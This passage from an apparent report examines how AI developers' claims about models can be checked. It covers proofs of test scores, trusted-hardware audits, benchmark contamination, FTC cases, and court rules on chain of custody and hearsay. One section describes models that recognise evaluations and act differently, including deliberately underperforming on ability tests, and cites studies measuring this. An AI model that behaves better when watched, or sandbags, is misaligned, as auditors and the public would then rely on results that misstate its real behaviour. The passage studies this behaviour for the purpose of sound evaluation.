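The test score is the output of a computation, so the developer can prove it with the same tools that prove a training step, usually with much less work. The proof can't establish whether the test measures the right ability or whether that ability carries over to new patients, because both depend on facts about images and people that the computation doesn't include.

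### Proving a test score

The hospital cannot repeat the developer's test if the developer keeps the weights secret. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use zero-knowledge proofs to get around this:

1. The developer translates the model into a list of equations and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the model on a public set of test images and records the answers.
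3. For each image, it produces a proof that a model with that hash gives that answer.
4. It publishes the proofs together. Anyone can check them, compare the answers with the correct labels, and work out the score.

If the proofs are valid, a single fixed model gave all of these answers for these images. A developer that made up its answers, or used a different model for the hard images, could not produce valid proofs.

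The time needed to produce a proof rises steeply with the size of the model. In South and colleagues' tests, one proof took 0.1 seconds for a simple regression and 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with about 20,000 weights. At that rate, a test of 2,000 images would take under two hours. For a language model with only 250,000 weights, one proof took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key, although checking it took less than three seconds. Newer systems are far faster, as the 131-second proof for a 13-billion-weight model shows.

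The developer also has to choose how much to reveal. If it publishes every answer, the hospital can work out separate scores for children or for women. South and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, where a good overall score can conceal much worse results for some groups. If the developer proves only the overall score, it keeps the individual answers private, but nobody else can check for such differences.

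### Running the test in trusted hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run the test inside a trusted execution environment instead. The auditor and the developer first check that the protected machine has loaded the software they expect. The auditor then sends it the test questions and the scoring program, and the developer sends the model, all encrypted, so neither sees the other's secrets. The machine runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. A public log stores the statement.

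Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and $0.12 on a GPU. The protected test therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU test, mostly because the prototype could not use a GPU. The researchers expect a version with a suitable GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times. Smaller models are cheaper to protect. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites earlier systems that ran two older image-recognition networks at 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal cost.

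Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, so Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers so that people can choose which report to believe. But a flaw in any one of those machines could then leak the model or the questions.

The protected machine had too little memory for the full model, so the design includes a signed statement that one file is a compressed version of another. The statement shows where the compressed file came from, but not that the two models perform equally well. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%, although a difference in setup accounts for part of the gap. A developer that signed one model's score but supplied the other model would be making a claim about a model nobody had tested.

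### Is the hospital using the model that passed?

South and colleagues point out that good models cost more to run, so a provider has a reason to advertise a good model and quietly supply a cheaper one. Under their scheme, the hospital can pick any past answer and challenge the provider to prove that the tested model produced it. Suppose the provider uses a cheaper model for a tenth of the X-rays, and the cheaper model's answers differ enough for a challenge to expose the switch. If the hospital challenges 30 answers at random, it has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of picking at least one that came from the cheaper model. Schnabl and colleagues' design goes further and attaches a signed statement to every answer.

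Customers of the large cloud services cannot yet make these checks. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both sell trusted hardware, but neither offers attested answers through its main service for running AI models. If the developer gives the hospital the model file to run on its own computers, the hospital can compare hashes instead.

### The same 95% at different hospitals

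A proved score may come from a very small test. A model that finds 19 of 20 pneumonia cases and one that finds 950 of 1,000 both have a detection rate of 95%. With 20 cases, the model's long-run rate on similar images could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. With 1,000 cases, the range is about 93% to 96%.

The 95% is also only the model's sensitivity, the share of patients with pneumonia whom it flags. It does not include false alarms. A program that flagged every image would have a sensitivity of 100% and be useless. The hospital also needs the specificity, which is the share of patients without pneumonia whom the model correctly leaves alone. Even with both figures, the value of an alarm depends on how common pneumonia is. The table shows what happens among 10,000 patients when sensitivity is always 95%:

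| Patients with pneumonia | Specificity | Pneumonias found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90% | 4,750 | 500 | 90% |
| 500 | 90% | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 500 | 60% | 475 | 3,800 | 11% |

The phrase "finds 95% of pneumonias" would be true in every row. The first row could describe a test set in which the developer included equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. A hospital that uses the same model on everyone who arrives with a cough might be in the second row, where two alarms in three are false. The developer can also shift the results from the second row towards the third, accidentally or deliberately, because most such models have an adjustable threshold. Lowering it makes the model flag more images, which raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity.

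A model's sensitivity can change at a new hospital if the mix of severe and mild cases is different. Suppose the model finds 99% of severe pneumonias and 79% of mild ones. If 80% of the test cases were severe, its sensitivity on the test is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79% = 95%. At a hospital where people come in earlier and only 30% of cases are severe, its sensitivity is 0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 79% = 85%. Among 500 patients with pneumonia, it would miss 75 instead of 25. The model's weights have not changed, and the proof that it scored 95% on the test cases is still valid.

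The hospital can learn its own figures by running the model for a few months without showing doctors the results, then comparing those results with the final diagnoses. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, the hospital would need about 2,000 patients to collect 100 cases.

### Does the test measure the ability it names?

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low.

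If staff X-rayed most of the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a recognisable mark on the image, the model could score well by learning to spot the mark rather than signs of illness. Its score would fall sharply at a hospital that used portable machines for everyone. Checking the proof would not reveal this, because the model did give those answers. An auditor could find the problem by removing the mark and testing the model again.

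A model can also score well because its training data included test examples, which researchers call contamination. In the X-ray case, suppose 600 of the 1,000 pneumonia images in the test were also in the training data, and the model classifies all of them correctly. If it also detects pneumonia in 350 of the other 400, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but its sensitivity on new images is only 87.5%.

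Leakage of test examples is a serious problem for language models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported in November that 96% of the test examples in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had leaked, along with 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. After seeing a few examples from a test, some models wrote out others from it, complete with the answers, which is hard to explain without leakage. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave contamination as a reason for abandoning that benchmark, which already had many faulty tests. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later reported that the best models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models became much better at programming during that time, so the rise alone is not evidence of leakage.

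Test questions reach training data through copies of the test files, blog posts that discuss the answers, practice questions used for fine-tuning, and deliberate cheating (*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, 2026). Developers often search for exact copies and delete them, but paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data derived from the questions can remain (*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, 2026). Outsiders cannot reliably detect what is left. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no detection method works consistently across types of contamination and stages of training.

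As with St Anne's images, a test's publisher could search a signed record of the training run for the exact questions, but could not find altered copies this way. For the X-ray model, the auditor should also look for other scans of the same patients.

It is safer to keep the test secret until the developer has fixed the model's weights. Trusted hardware makes this practical, since the developer never needs to see the questions. But the hospital can learn little from a high score on a secret test unless someone it trusts has examined the questions. South and colleagues call such results "information-free in a vacuum" and suggest that a regulator or company could run a respected private test.

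Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a few companies, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons instead of 50%. The researchers also submitted their own models to the real Arena and gained from multiple entries even when the models were identical, so some of the advantage was luck.

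### Workado's 98%

In two American cases, companies were accused of making inaccurate claims about both training and performance. Both companies settled, so no court has tested the allegations below.

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. In October 2023 it advertised the tool on its website as 98.3% accurate and trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. In the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the agency alleged that Workado had not trained the model but had taken it from Hugging Face, where two Norwegian students had published it alongside their undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on abstracts of research articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. On other kinds of text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

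The last figure, 53.2%, is the detector's sensitivity, meaning the share of AI-written text it correctly flagged. The FTC publicised it as an accuracy rate of 53%, and its consumer-protection director compared the product to a coin toss. But a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human writing, and this detector probably did much better. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, it correctly identified about 96% of the human texts. It was still far from 98% accurate on the marketing copy that Workado's customers mostly wanted to check.

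An honest provenance record would have exposed the claim about blogs and Wikipedia, and one already existed. The students state on their Hugging Face page that they trained their academic detectors on 20,000 items from a collection of research abstracts (andreas122001, 2023, *roberta-academic-detector*). The page's history goes back to May 2023, five months before the advertisement. A customer who knew which model Workado used could have read the page and begun to doubt the 98% figure too.

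Somebody still had to test the tool on marketing copy to find out how well it worked there. The students' other models show why a list of training data is a poor substitute for such a test. They trained one version on both Wikipedia introductions and 10,000 research abstracts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.997 on Wikipedia text but only 0.829 on abstracts. Workado's accuracy claim could therefore have been false even if its claim about broad training was true.

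The FTC formally charged Workado only over the accuracy claim, and it approved the final order in August 2025. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*.

### IntelliVision's millions of faces

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. It advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" and told business customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC's formal charges in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* included the training claim. The agency alleged that the company had trained on images of about 100,000 people and used software to generate multiple variants of those images.

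A provenance record could have exposed this only if it showed which images came from the same person and which ones software had generated. Each variant is a different file with its own hash, so a signed list of the training images alone might have had millions of entries and seemed to support the advertisement.

Checking the claims about accuracy and bias required tests. IntelliVision had submitted its software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that compares facial recognition systems. According to the FTC, the results showed different error rates by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, the software also ranked outside the top 100 on how often it failed to match two pictures of the same person. The company did better in another NIST test, in which software searches a database for a face. Biometric Update found that an algorithm IntelliVision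 submitted in 2022 ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of that test. Neither test clearly supports a claim to be among the best, but the company's ranking varied considerably depending on which one someone chose to quote.

Even a truthful record of millions of real faces, balanced by sex and ethnicity, could not have established "zero bias". Some faces may be harder to match in poor light, for example, and only a comparison of error rates between groups would reveal that.

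The order became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years. Before IntelliVision makes claims about accuracy or bias, it must have competent and reliable testing to support them. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) explains that the test records must state the number and source of both the images and the different people in them. Generating variants of images would therefore no longer make a test look larger than it was.

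### The evidence must come first

Under FTC policy from the 1980s, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before it advertises the claim, so the FTC did not have to show that Workado's 98% was false. How much evidence a company needs depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests.

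A true claim can therefore break the rule. If the X-ray developer advertises 95% in March and runs its first proper test in April, it has broken the rule even if the result is 96%. The FTC may consider the later result when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order should be, but the result does not excuse the company. If the charge is instead that a claim is false, it doesn't matter when anyone gathered the evidence.

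Integrity attestations can help a developer show that it followed this rule. With a trusted timestamp on its test report, the developer can show that the report existed before the advertisement and hasn't been changed since. A timestamp would not have helped Workado. The students' results existed when it made its claim, but they were for academic text, and Workado used them to sell a tool for checking marketing copy.

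Evidence can also go out of date. Workado's order requires the company to have sufficient and timely evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim. CyberScoop takes this to mean that it must retest every time. The wording seems to allow an older test if it is still good evidence, but new AI writing tools appear so often that a detector's results may not stay valid for long. The proposed order, described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), also required the company to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, which would let customers see what kind of text it had tested.

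### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. An image classifier like the X-ray model is unlikely to do this, but a medical chatbot built on a large language model might.

Suppose such a chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's tests, it will refuse about 97% of the auditor's requests. If it mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, it will refuse about 90% of dangerous requests from the public. Even if the auditor records every answer faithfully and signs the result, the chatbot will fail more than three times as often in use as in the audit. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in use, because it may behave badly in a simulation if it recognises that nothing there has real consequences. In a test of ability,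 a model may deliberately do worse than it can.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. The researchers showed each model records of conversations and programming sessions and asked whether each came from a test. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest. Because the researchers asked the question directly, the scores measure how well the models recognise tests when prompted, not how often they notice a test unprompted or act on it.

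Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 smaller, openly available models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found weaker recognition of tests, with a best score of 0.714. When they used prompts that separated a test's purpose from its format, the best score fell to 0.622 and some of the stronger models dropped to about chance, because those models had mostly been recognising formatting such as multiple-choice layouts.

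They also found that framing can change behaviour. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests, as scored by an AI judge, was 18.0% with the original wording, 12.2% when the prompt stated that the situation was real, and 13.2% when it stated that a grader would assess the answer. The models were on average more cautious when told that the situation was real. This does not support the argument by Nayan and colleagues that test results overstate how safely models behave in use, though they may be right about some models. Telling a model that a situation is real is also not the same as using it in a real situation.

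An auditor cannot correct a test result by subtracting a fixed amount for the model's awareness of being tested. Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of recognition, behaviour and internal signals with one another, and only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

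## What an intact chain of custody proves in court

Suppose the hospital buys the X-ray model, finds that it misses far too many pneumonias, and sues the developer for misdescribing it. The developer brings to court its signed statement, the dataset, and a log of everyone who has handled the files since it hashed them. Such a log is a chain of custody, the documented sequence of people who held an item and what they did with it. American courts have long experience with these logs, mostly for drugs, guns and blood samples. Their rules keep apart three questions:

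- Is the item what the party offering it says it is? This is authenticity.
- May the party use a statement in the item to prove that the statement is true? This is the hearsay question.
- How strongly should the evidence count? This is its weight, which the jury decides, or the judge if there is no jury.

An intact chain of custody helps mainly with authenticity, where the law demands the least.

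### The low bar for authenticity

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (United States Code, *Article IX. Authentication and Identification*, 2011), a party authenticating an item needs only enough evidence to "support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the item is probably genuine, and one witness who recognises it may be enough for that. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that advises the federal courts on evidence rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

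Most courts and scholars have assumed that a party offering an item must support with evidence whatever facts make the item relevant to the case. Johnson (2025) argues that the party has to support only what it chooses to claim about the item. On Johnson's reading, the X-ray developer could offer its label file as "the labels we hashed on 1 March" and call the employee who hashed it to testify. If the developer called the same file "the labels our radiologists entered", it would need evidence about who entered them. It could authenticate the file under either description without showing that any label is correct.

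A witness can identify many items by sight, such as a gun they found. But one bag of white powder looks like another, so the prosecution has to account for where the bag has been. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 901 Commentary* quotes the federal drafters, who included among their examples of suitable testimony showing that officers took narcotics from the accused and "accounting for custody". Typically, the officer who seizes the bag seals and labels it, a clerk stores it, and a chemist signs it out and back in.

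The chain does not have to be perfect for a judge to admit the evidence. In Gallego v. United States (1960), a federal appeals court told trial judges to consider the nature of the item, how it was stored, and the likelihood of tampering. A judge may admit the item if it probably has not changed in any important way. The court also presumed that public officials had handled the evidence properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A defendant who argues only that an officer could have switched the item will usually fail to get it excluded.

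In United States v. Lott (1988), another appeals court wrote that gaps in the chain "normally go to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility". If nobody can say where an evidence bag was for a weekend, the jury will probably still see it, and the defence lawyer can tell them about the gap. The rule does not cover a gap so bad that no reasonable jury could accept the item as the original.

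The rule about gaps would help the X-ray developer. It could not rely on the presumption about officials, because it is a private company with money at stake, so it would have to show how it handled the files.

Courts may require stronger proof of authenticity when a party alleges that an item is an AI-generated fake. Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) under which that party would first have to produce evidence that the item is fake. The other side would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey said they had dealt with such a dispute.

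### Certifying a copy by its hash

Until 2017, a party that wanted to authenticate a digital record usually had to bring a witness. This often wasted money because the other side would concede authenticity before the witness testified or would not challenge the testimony. Since 1 December 2017, two additions to Rule 902 have allowed a written certificate instead. *How two new rules for self-authentication will save you time and money* explains that the additions combine an existing way of authenticating the output of a process with the certificates companies already used for business records.

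Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, such as a log from a training run. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. To use the second rule for its dataset, the X-ray developer would proceed roughly like this:

1. A qualified technician computes the hash of the original dataset and the hash of the copy for the court.
2. She certifies in writing that she did so and that the two are identical.
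3. The developer gives the hospital notice before the trial, with a fair chance to examine the data and challenge the certificate.

The committee notes published with the *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* accept matching hashes as reliable evidence that two files are exact duplicates, and allow for better methods. But a person, such as the technician who compared the hashes, must sign a certificate containing information that would be sufficient if given as testimony at trial. The developer's digital signature on its dataset therefore does not meet the rule by itself.

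The committee was careful to say that a certificate establishes authenticity and nothing more. It gave three examples:

- In a defamation case, the plaintiff authenticates a printout of a web page. The defendant can still argue that he did not put the statement there.
- A party authenticates a spreadsheet. This shows that it came from the computer, and the other side can still argue that its figures are unreliable.
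- Prosecutors authenticate data copied from a hard drive. The accused can still object that the files contain hearsay, or deny having put them on the drive.

All three have counterparts in the hospital's case. The developer could authenticate a clinic's consent log and the spreadsheet of labels, and the hospital could still argue that a receptionist had ticked the boxes in the log and that a tenth of the labels were wrong. If the hospital found pictures from St Anne's on the developer's drive, the two sides could agree that the copy was exact and still dispute who had put the pictures there and why. Joseph discusses this point under the heading "Authenticity, Not Admissibility" in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*.

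In practice, the notes are a better guide than the wording of Rule 902(13), which applies to a process that "produces an accurate result" and so seems to require that the record be correct. A court that accepts a certificate for the developer's spreadsheet has not found that the labels are accurate. The phrase "produces an accurate result" comes from Rule 901(b)(9), and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that it confuses authentication with reliability. The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, has warned that abolishing Rule 901(b)(9) could have unintended effects on simple machine-generated evidence.

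The same package of amendments restricted the "ancient documents" exception, under which a party only had to show that a document was authentic and at least 20 years old to use it as proof that what it said was true. The committee remarked that a document "does not magically become reliable enough" when it turns 20. It had tolerated the exception because lawyers seldom used it, but computers now preserve enormous numbers of old files. The committee first proposed abolishing the exception, but lawyers who depend on old paper, for instance in lawsuits over pollution or slow-developing diseases, objected. The committee instead limited the exception to documents prepared before 1998.

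Under a 2016 Vermont law, a party can authenticate a blockchain record with a sworn declaration, and a court will presume certain facts about the record, such as when someone added it to the chain. The law states that these presumptions do not extend to whether the contents are true.

### What the developer can use its own statement to prove

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot question the person who made the statement, but there are many exceptions. Whether a statement is hearsay depends on what a party wants to prove with it, so the X-ray developer's attestation could be hearsay when used for one purpose and not for another.

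A developer's attestation is hearsay if the developer offers it to prove that radiologists labelled the images, but not if the hospital offers it against the developer, because the federal rules exclude a party's own statements from the definition of hearsay when an opponent uses them. Whether the attestation is hearsay also depends on what it is offered to prove. If a patient sues the hospital for buying a bad model, the hospital could offer the attestation to show what the developer had told it, which might make the purchase look reasonable even if the attestation was false.

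The developer could try the exception for business records. It covers a record made as a regular part of the business, at about the time of the event, by someone with knowledge or from information that person supplied. The exception does not apply if the circumstances suggest that the record is untrustworthy. A log that engineers keep for every training run might qualify, but a statement drafted to persuade hospitals to buy is much less likely to. In Palmer v. Hoffman (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's account of a crash as a routine record, because the railway had collected it mainly for use in lawsuits.

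The developer's attestation may also repeat a clinic's report of what a radiologist concluded, and each layer then needs its own hearsay exception. The patient's words "I agree" are not hearsay when someone offers them to show that she consented, because saying them is how a person consents. A clinic's later statement that she agreed is hearsay if someone offers it to prove that she did.

A log that software writes by itself usually falls outside the hearsay rule because no person made the statement. In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a marker and coordinates to show that officers had arrested a man on the American side of the border. An appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed and labelled it automatically. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed the marker and typed the label. By that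 reasoning, an automatic entry recording which batch went into training step 12,000 is not hearsay, but a radiologist's typed label of "pneumonia" is hearsay if the developer offers it to prove that the patient was ill.

This leaves a gap for AI. No evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, as the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out in an abstract posted by Solum (2026) in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule fits AI badly, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

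For the labels, the three questions come out like this:

| Question | What the developer could bring | What the hospital could still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity: are these the labels that the developer hashed? | A technician's certificate that the hashes match | Somebody changed the labels before the developer hashed them |
| Hearsay: may the labels serve as proof that the patients had pneumonia? | The radiologists as witnesses, or evidence that the labels are routine medical records | The developer ordered the labels for a product, so they are not routine medical records |
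| Weight: how far should the jury believe them? | An independent relabelling of a random sample | Laboratory results that contradict the labels |

### Why a certificate does not replace the analyst

In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment adds a stronger protection, the accused's right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court has had to decide whether a person who writes a laboratory certificate is such a witness.

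At Luis Melendez-Diaz's drug trial, prosecutors submitted three sworn certificates from a state laboratory, which gave the weight of powder that police had seized and stated that it contained cocaine. The analysts who made the certificates did not testify. In Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts (2009), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this violated his right to question them. The certificates were equivalent to testimony because the analysts had made them to prove a fact at a trial, so the analysts were witnesses.

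Massachusetts argued that a neutral scientific test differs from an eyewitness's memory. The majority answered that analysts can be dishonest or incompetent, and that questioning them is one way to find out. The certificates gave only results, so Melendez-Diaz did not know which tests the analysts had run, or whether reading the results took judgment they might have lacked. He could have summoned the analysts himself, but the majority held that the prosecution has to produce its own witnesses. The dissenters feared that guilty people would go free whenever an overworked analyst could not get to court. The majority pointed out that states could require defendants to ask for the analyst in advance, and that many defendants would not ask.

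The Court held that the prosecution must show the chain of custody but need not call every person in it, and the majority quoted the sentence from Lott about gaps and weight. It also distinguished the analyst from a clerk, who may certify in writing that a copy of an existing record is accurate but may not create a new record as evidence against the accused. A technician who certifies under Rule 902(14) that two hashes match looks much more like the clerk. Someone who reads 300 X-rays for a fraud prosecution and signs a report that 40 labels are wrong is doing what the analysts did.

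In Smith v. Arizona (2024), prosecutors called a substitute analyst after the analyst who had tested the drugs had left the laboratory. He had taken no part in the tests, but he read her notes and report, told the jury what they contained, and gave his own opinion that the items were methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis. The Supreme Court rejected Arizona's argument that her notes served only to explain his opinion, because his opinion had support only if her notes were true, so the jury was relying on her word. The Court sent the case back for the Arizona courts to decide whether her notes were "testimonial", the kind of statement that the Sixth Amendment covers.

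Lower courts have since disagreed about whether an expert may rely on such a report without telling the jury what it contains. Furman reports that most appear to forbid this too, and his committee has put off changing its rule on expert testimony because the Supreme Court will probably settle the question.

Neither decision would bind the court in the hospital's lawsuit, since the right belongs only to criminal defendants. In a civil case, the federal rules let an expert rely on someone else's report if experts in the field reasonably would. But the reasoning about the notes applies to any second-hand claim. If the developer's chief engineer testifies that the labels are accurate because an auditor's signed report says so, the hospital learns only what the auditor thought. It would want to ask the auditor how long she spent on each image and whether she had seen the original label first.

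### The chemist who did not test the drugs

The certificates in the Melendez-Diaz case came from the William A. Hinton State Laboratory Institute in Boston. When the Supreme Court ruled, a chemist named Annie Dookhan had been working there for more than five years.

Dookhan was the laboratory's most productive chemist and reported results for several times as many samples as her typical colleague. One colleague remarked that he never saw her at a microscope. Supervisors heard such worries and did little. She later admitted to dry-labbing, which meant gathering samples that looked alike, testing a few, and certifying the rest as if she had tested each one. At least a few times, she also added a known drug to a negative sample to make it test positive.

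Her downfall began with a breach of custody in June 2011, when she took 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out. She later filled in the log and forged an evidence officer's initials. The laboratory stopped her from testing drugs but treated the matter as a paperwork problem, and prosecutors did not hear about it for months. She resigned in March 2012. The state police took over the laboratory that summer and interviewed her former colleagues, who described misconduct that went well beyond the log. In August she confessed to detectives, and the governor closed the laboratory within days. She pleaded guilty in November 2013 to charges that included obstructing justice, tampering with evidence and perjury, and a judge sentenced her to three to five years in prison.

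A perfect custody log would have dealt with only part of this:

| What Dookhan did | Would a perfect custody log have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Certified samples that she had not tested | No, because she had signed for the samples and was entitled to hold them |
| Added a drug to samples in her care | Probably not, because the log showed who had a sample, not what she did with it |
| Took 90 samples without signing them out | Yes |
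| Forged an officer's initials in the log | Yes, if the officer had to sign with a key that only he held |
| Claimed a master's degree that she did not have | No |

The false results did by far the most damage. Even if every sample had passed from officer to clerk to Dookhan and back with a valid digital signature at each step, she could still have certified a white powder as cocaine just by looking at it, and her certificate would have carried a valid signature too. The log did help indirectly, because its missing entries gave her supervisors a definite breach to act on after years of vague suspicion. It took interviews and a confession to establish the rest of her misconduct.

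Cross-examination did not catch her either. She testified under oath in many trials and lied about her degree in some of them. Most defendants pleaded guilty after seeing a certificate, so they never had the chance to question her. The right that Melendez-Diaz won is valuable, but it works best when the lawyer already has a reason to be suspicious, such as a laboratory's workload figures or the raw output of its machines.

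Once Dookhan was proved to have lied, even those of her certificates that may have been true could no longer be trusted. In Commonwealth v. Scott (2014), the highest court in Massachusetts observed that even honest testimony from her would probably not settle whether she had tested the sample in a particular case. The court at first left defendants to seek relief one by one, which was unworkable for so many cases. In January 2017 it ordered prosecutors to identify the cases they could and would retry without her evidence and to drop the rest. They kept only a few hundred, and in April 2017 the court dismissed 21,587 cases.

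The same problem could affect a dataset. If the X-ray developer learns that one radiologist approved many of her 20,000 labels without looking at the images, all 20,000 are in doubt, because nobody can tell from her signatures which images she read. The developer is in a better position than Massachusetts because it still has the images and can pay someone else to read them.

### When the law presumes that the computer was right

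Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in court had to prove that the computer had worked properly. The Law Gazette recounts that the Post Office lobbied against this requirement before the Law Commission recommended its repeal in 1997. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Horizon was faulty, so its printouts could be authentic records of what it had calculated and still show losses that had never happened. A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption in theory, but Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the burden often falls on the party who knows least about the technology. Parliament quashed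 hundreds of the convictions in a single Act in May 2024. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked whether the presumption was still appropriate, but reform has been slow. In March 2026 Lord Beamish complained that a plan to work through the rules of criminal procedure would leave the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

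American rule-makers have tried to prevent a similar problem with AI. When an expert relies on an AI system, the judge examines whether the system is reliable, but a party might avoid this by calling a witness who only ran the system. Proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would apply the same reliability test to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Many commentators found that term too broad. In May 2026 Furman's committee declined to advance the rule and redrafted it to cover only AI, with an expert ordinarily required. Under the draft note, judges would consider, among other things, whether the training data represent the people in the case and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics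 and Questions for Consideration*, submitted by a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Powder and files

Developers borrow the phrase "chain of custody" for data, which for some purposes are easier to protect than drugs. The prosecution has to account for a bag of powder throughout its journey because no one can tell by looking at it afterwards whether it is the same powder. If eight people handle the bag and each has an independent 1% chance of tampering with it unnoticed, the chance that nobody has tampered with it is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, and each new handler lowers it. If a file's original hash is kept safe, a match at the end shows that the file has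 not changed, however many people have handled it.

That protection starts only when someone computes the hash. An X-ray may pass from the scanner to the clinic's archive, then to a contractor who removes the patient's name, and then to a labelling company before the developer hashes it. Until then, the developer is in the same position as the police with their powder, and usually has worse records.

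A hash check is also stricter than the legal standard. Under the Gallego decision, the item must not have changed in important respects, so a bag that is a gram lighter after testing is still the same evidence. If the clinic converts an X-ray to another file format, the hash changes completely, even if every pixel stays the same. The developer must then rely on a witness again to explain the conversion.

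A more serious difficulty is that a custody log for a file covers only one copy. A bag of powder can be in only one place, so a complete log that puts it in a locked cabinet all weekend also shows that nobody was using it elsewhere. With files, the developer may hold a perfect log for the St Anne's images on its secure server, with no entry since they arrived, while an engineer trains on a second copy from a memory stick. The files on the server would still match their original hashes, because copying a file does not alter it.

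Data are also better suited to retesting than drug samples are. Chemists use up a little of a sample with each test, and police eventually destroy what is left. After Dookhan added cocaine to a sample, an honest chemist who retested it would have confirmed her false result. The developer can give ten radiologists exact copies of its X-rays without using any up, and one radiologist's mistakes cannot contaminate another's copy.

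But the chemist has the powder itself, and if enough of it is left, an honest laboratory can find out whether it contains cocaine, which is the fact in dispute. The X-ray label is about a patient who may have recovered or died years ago, and the developer has only a picture of her chest.

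## Attestations as testimony

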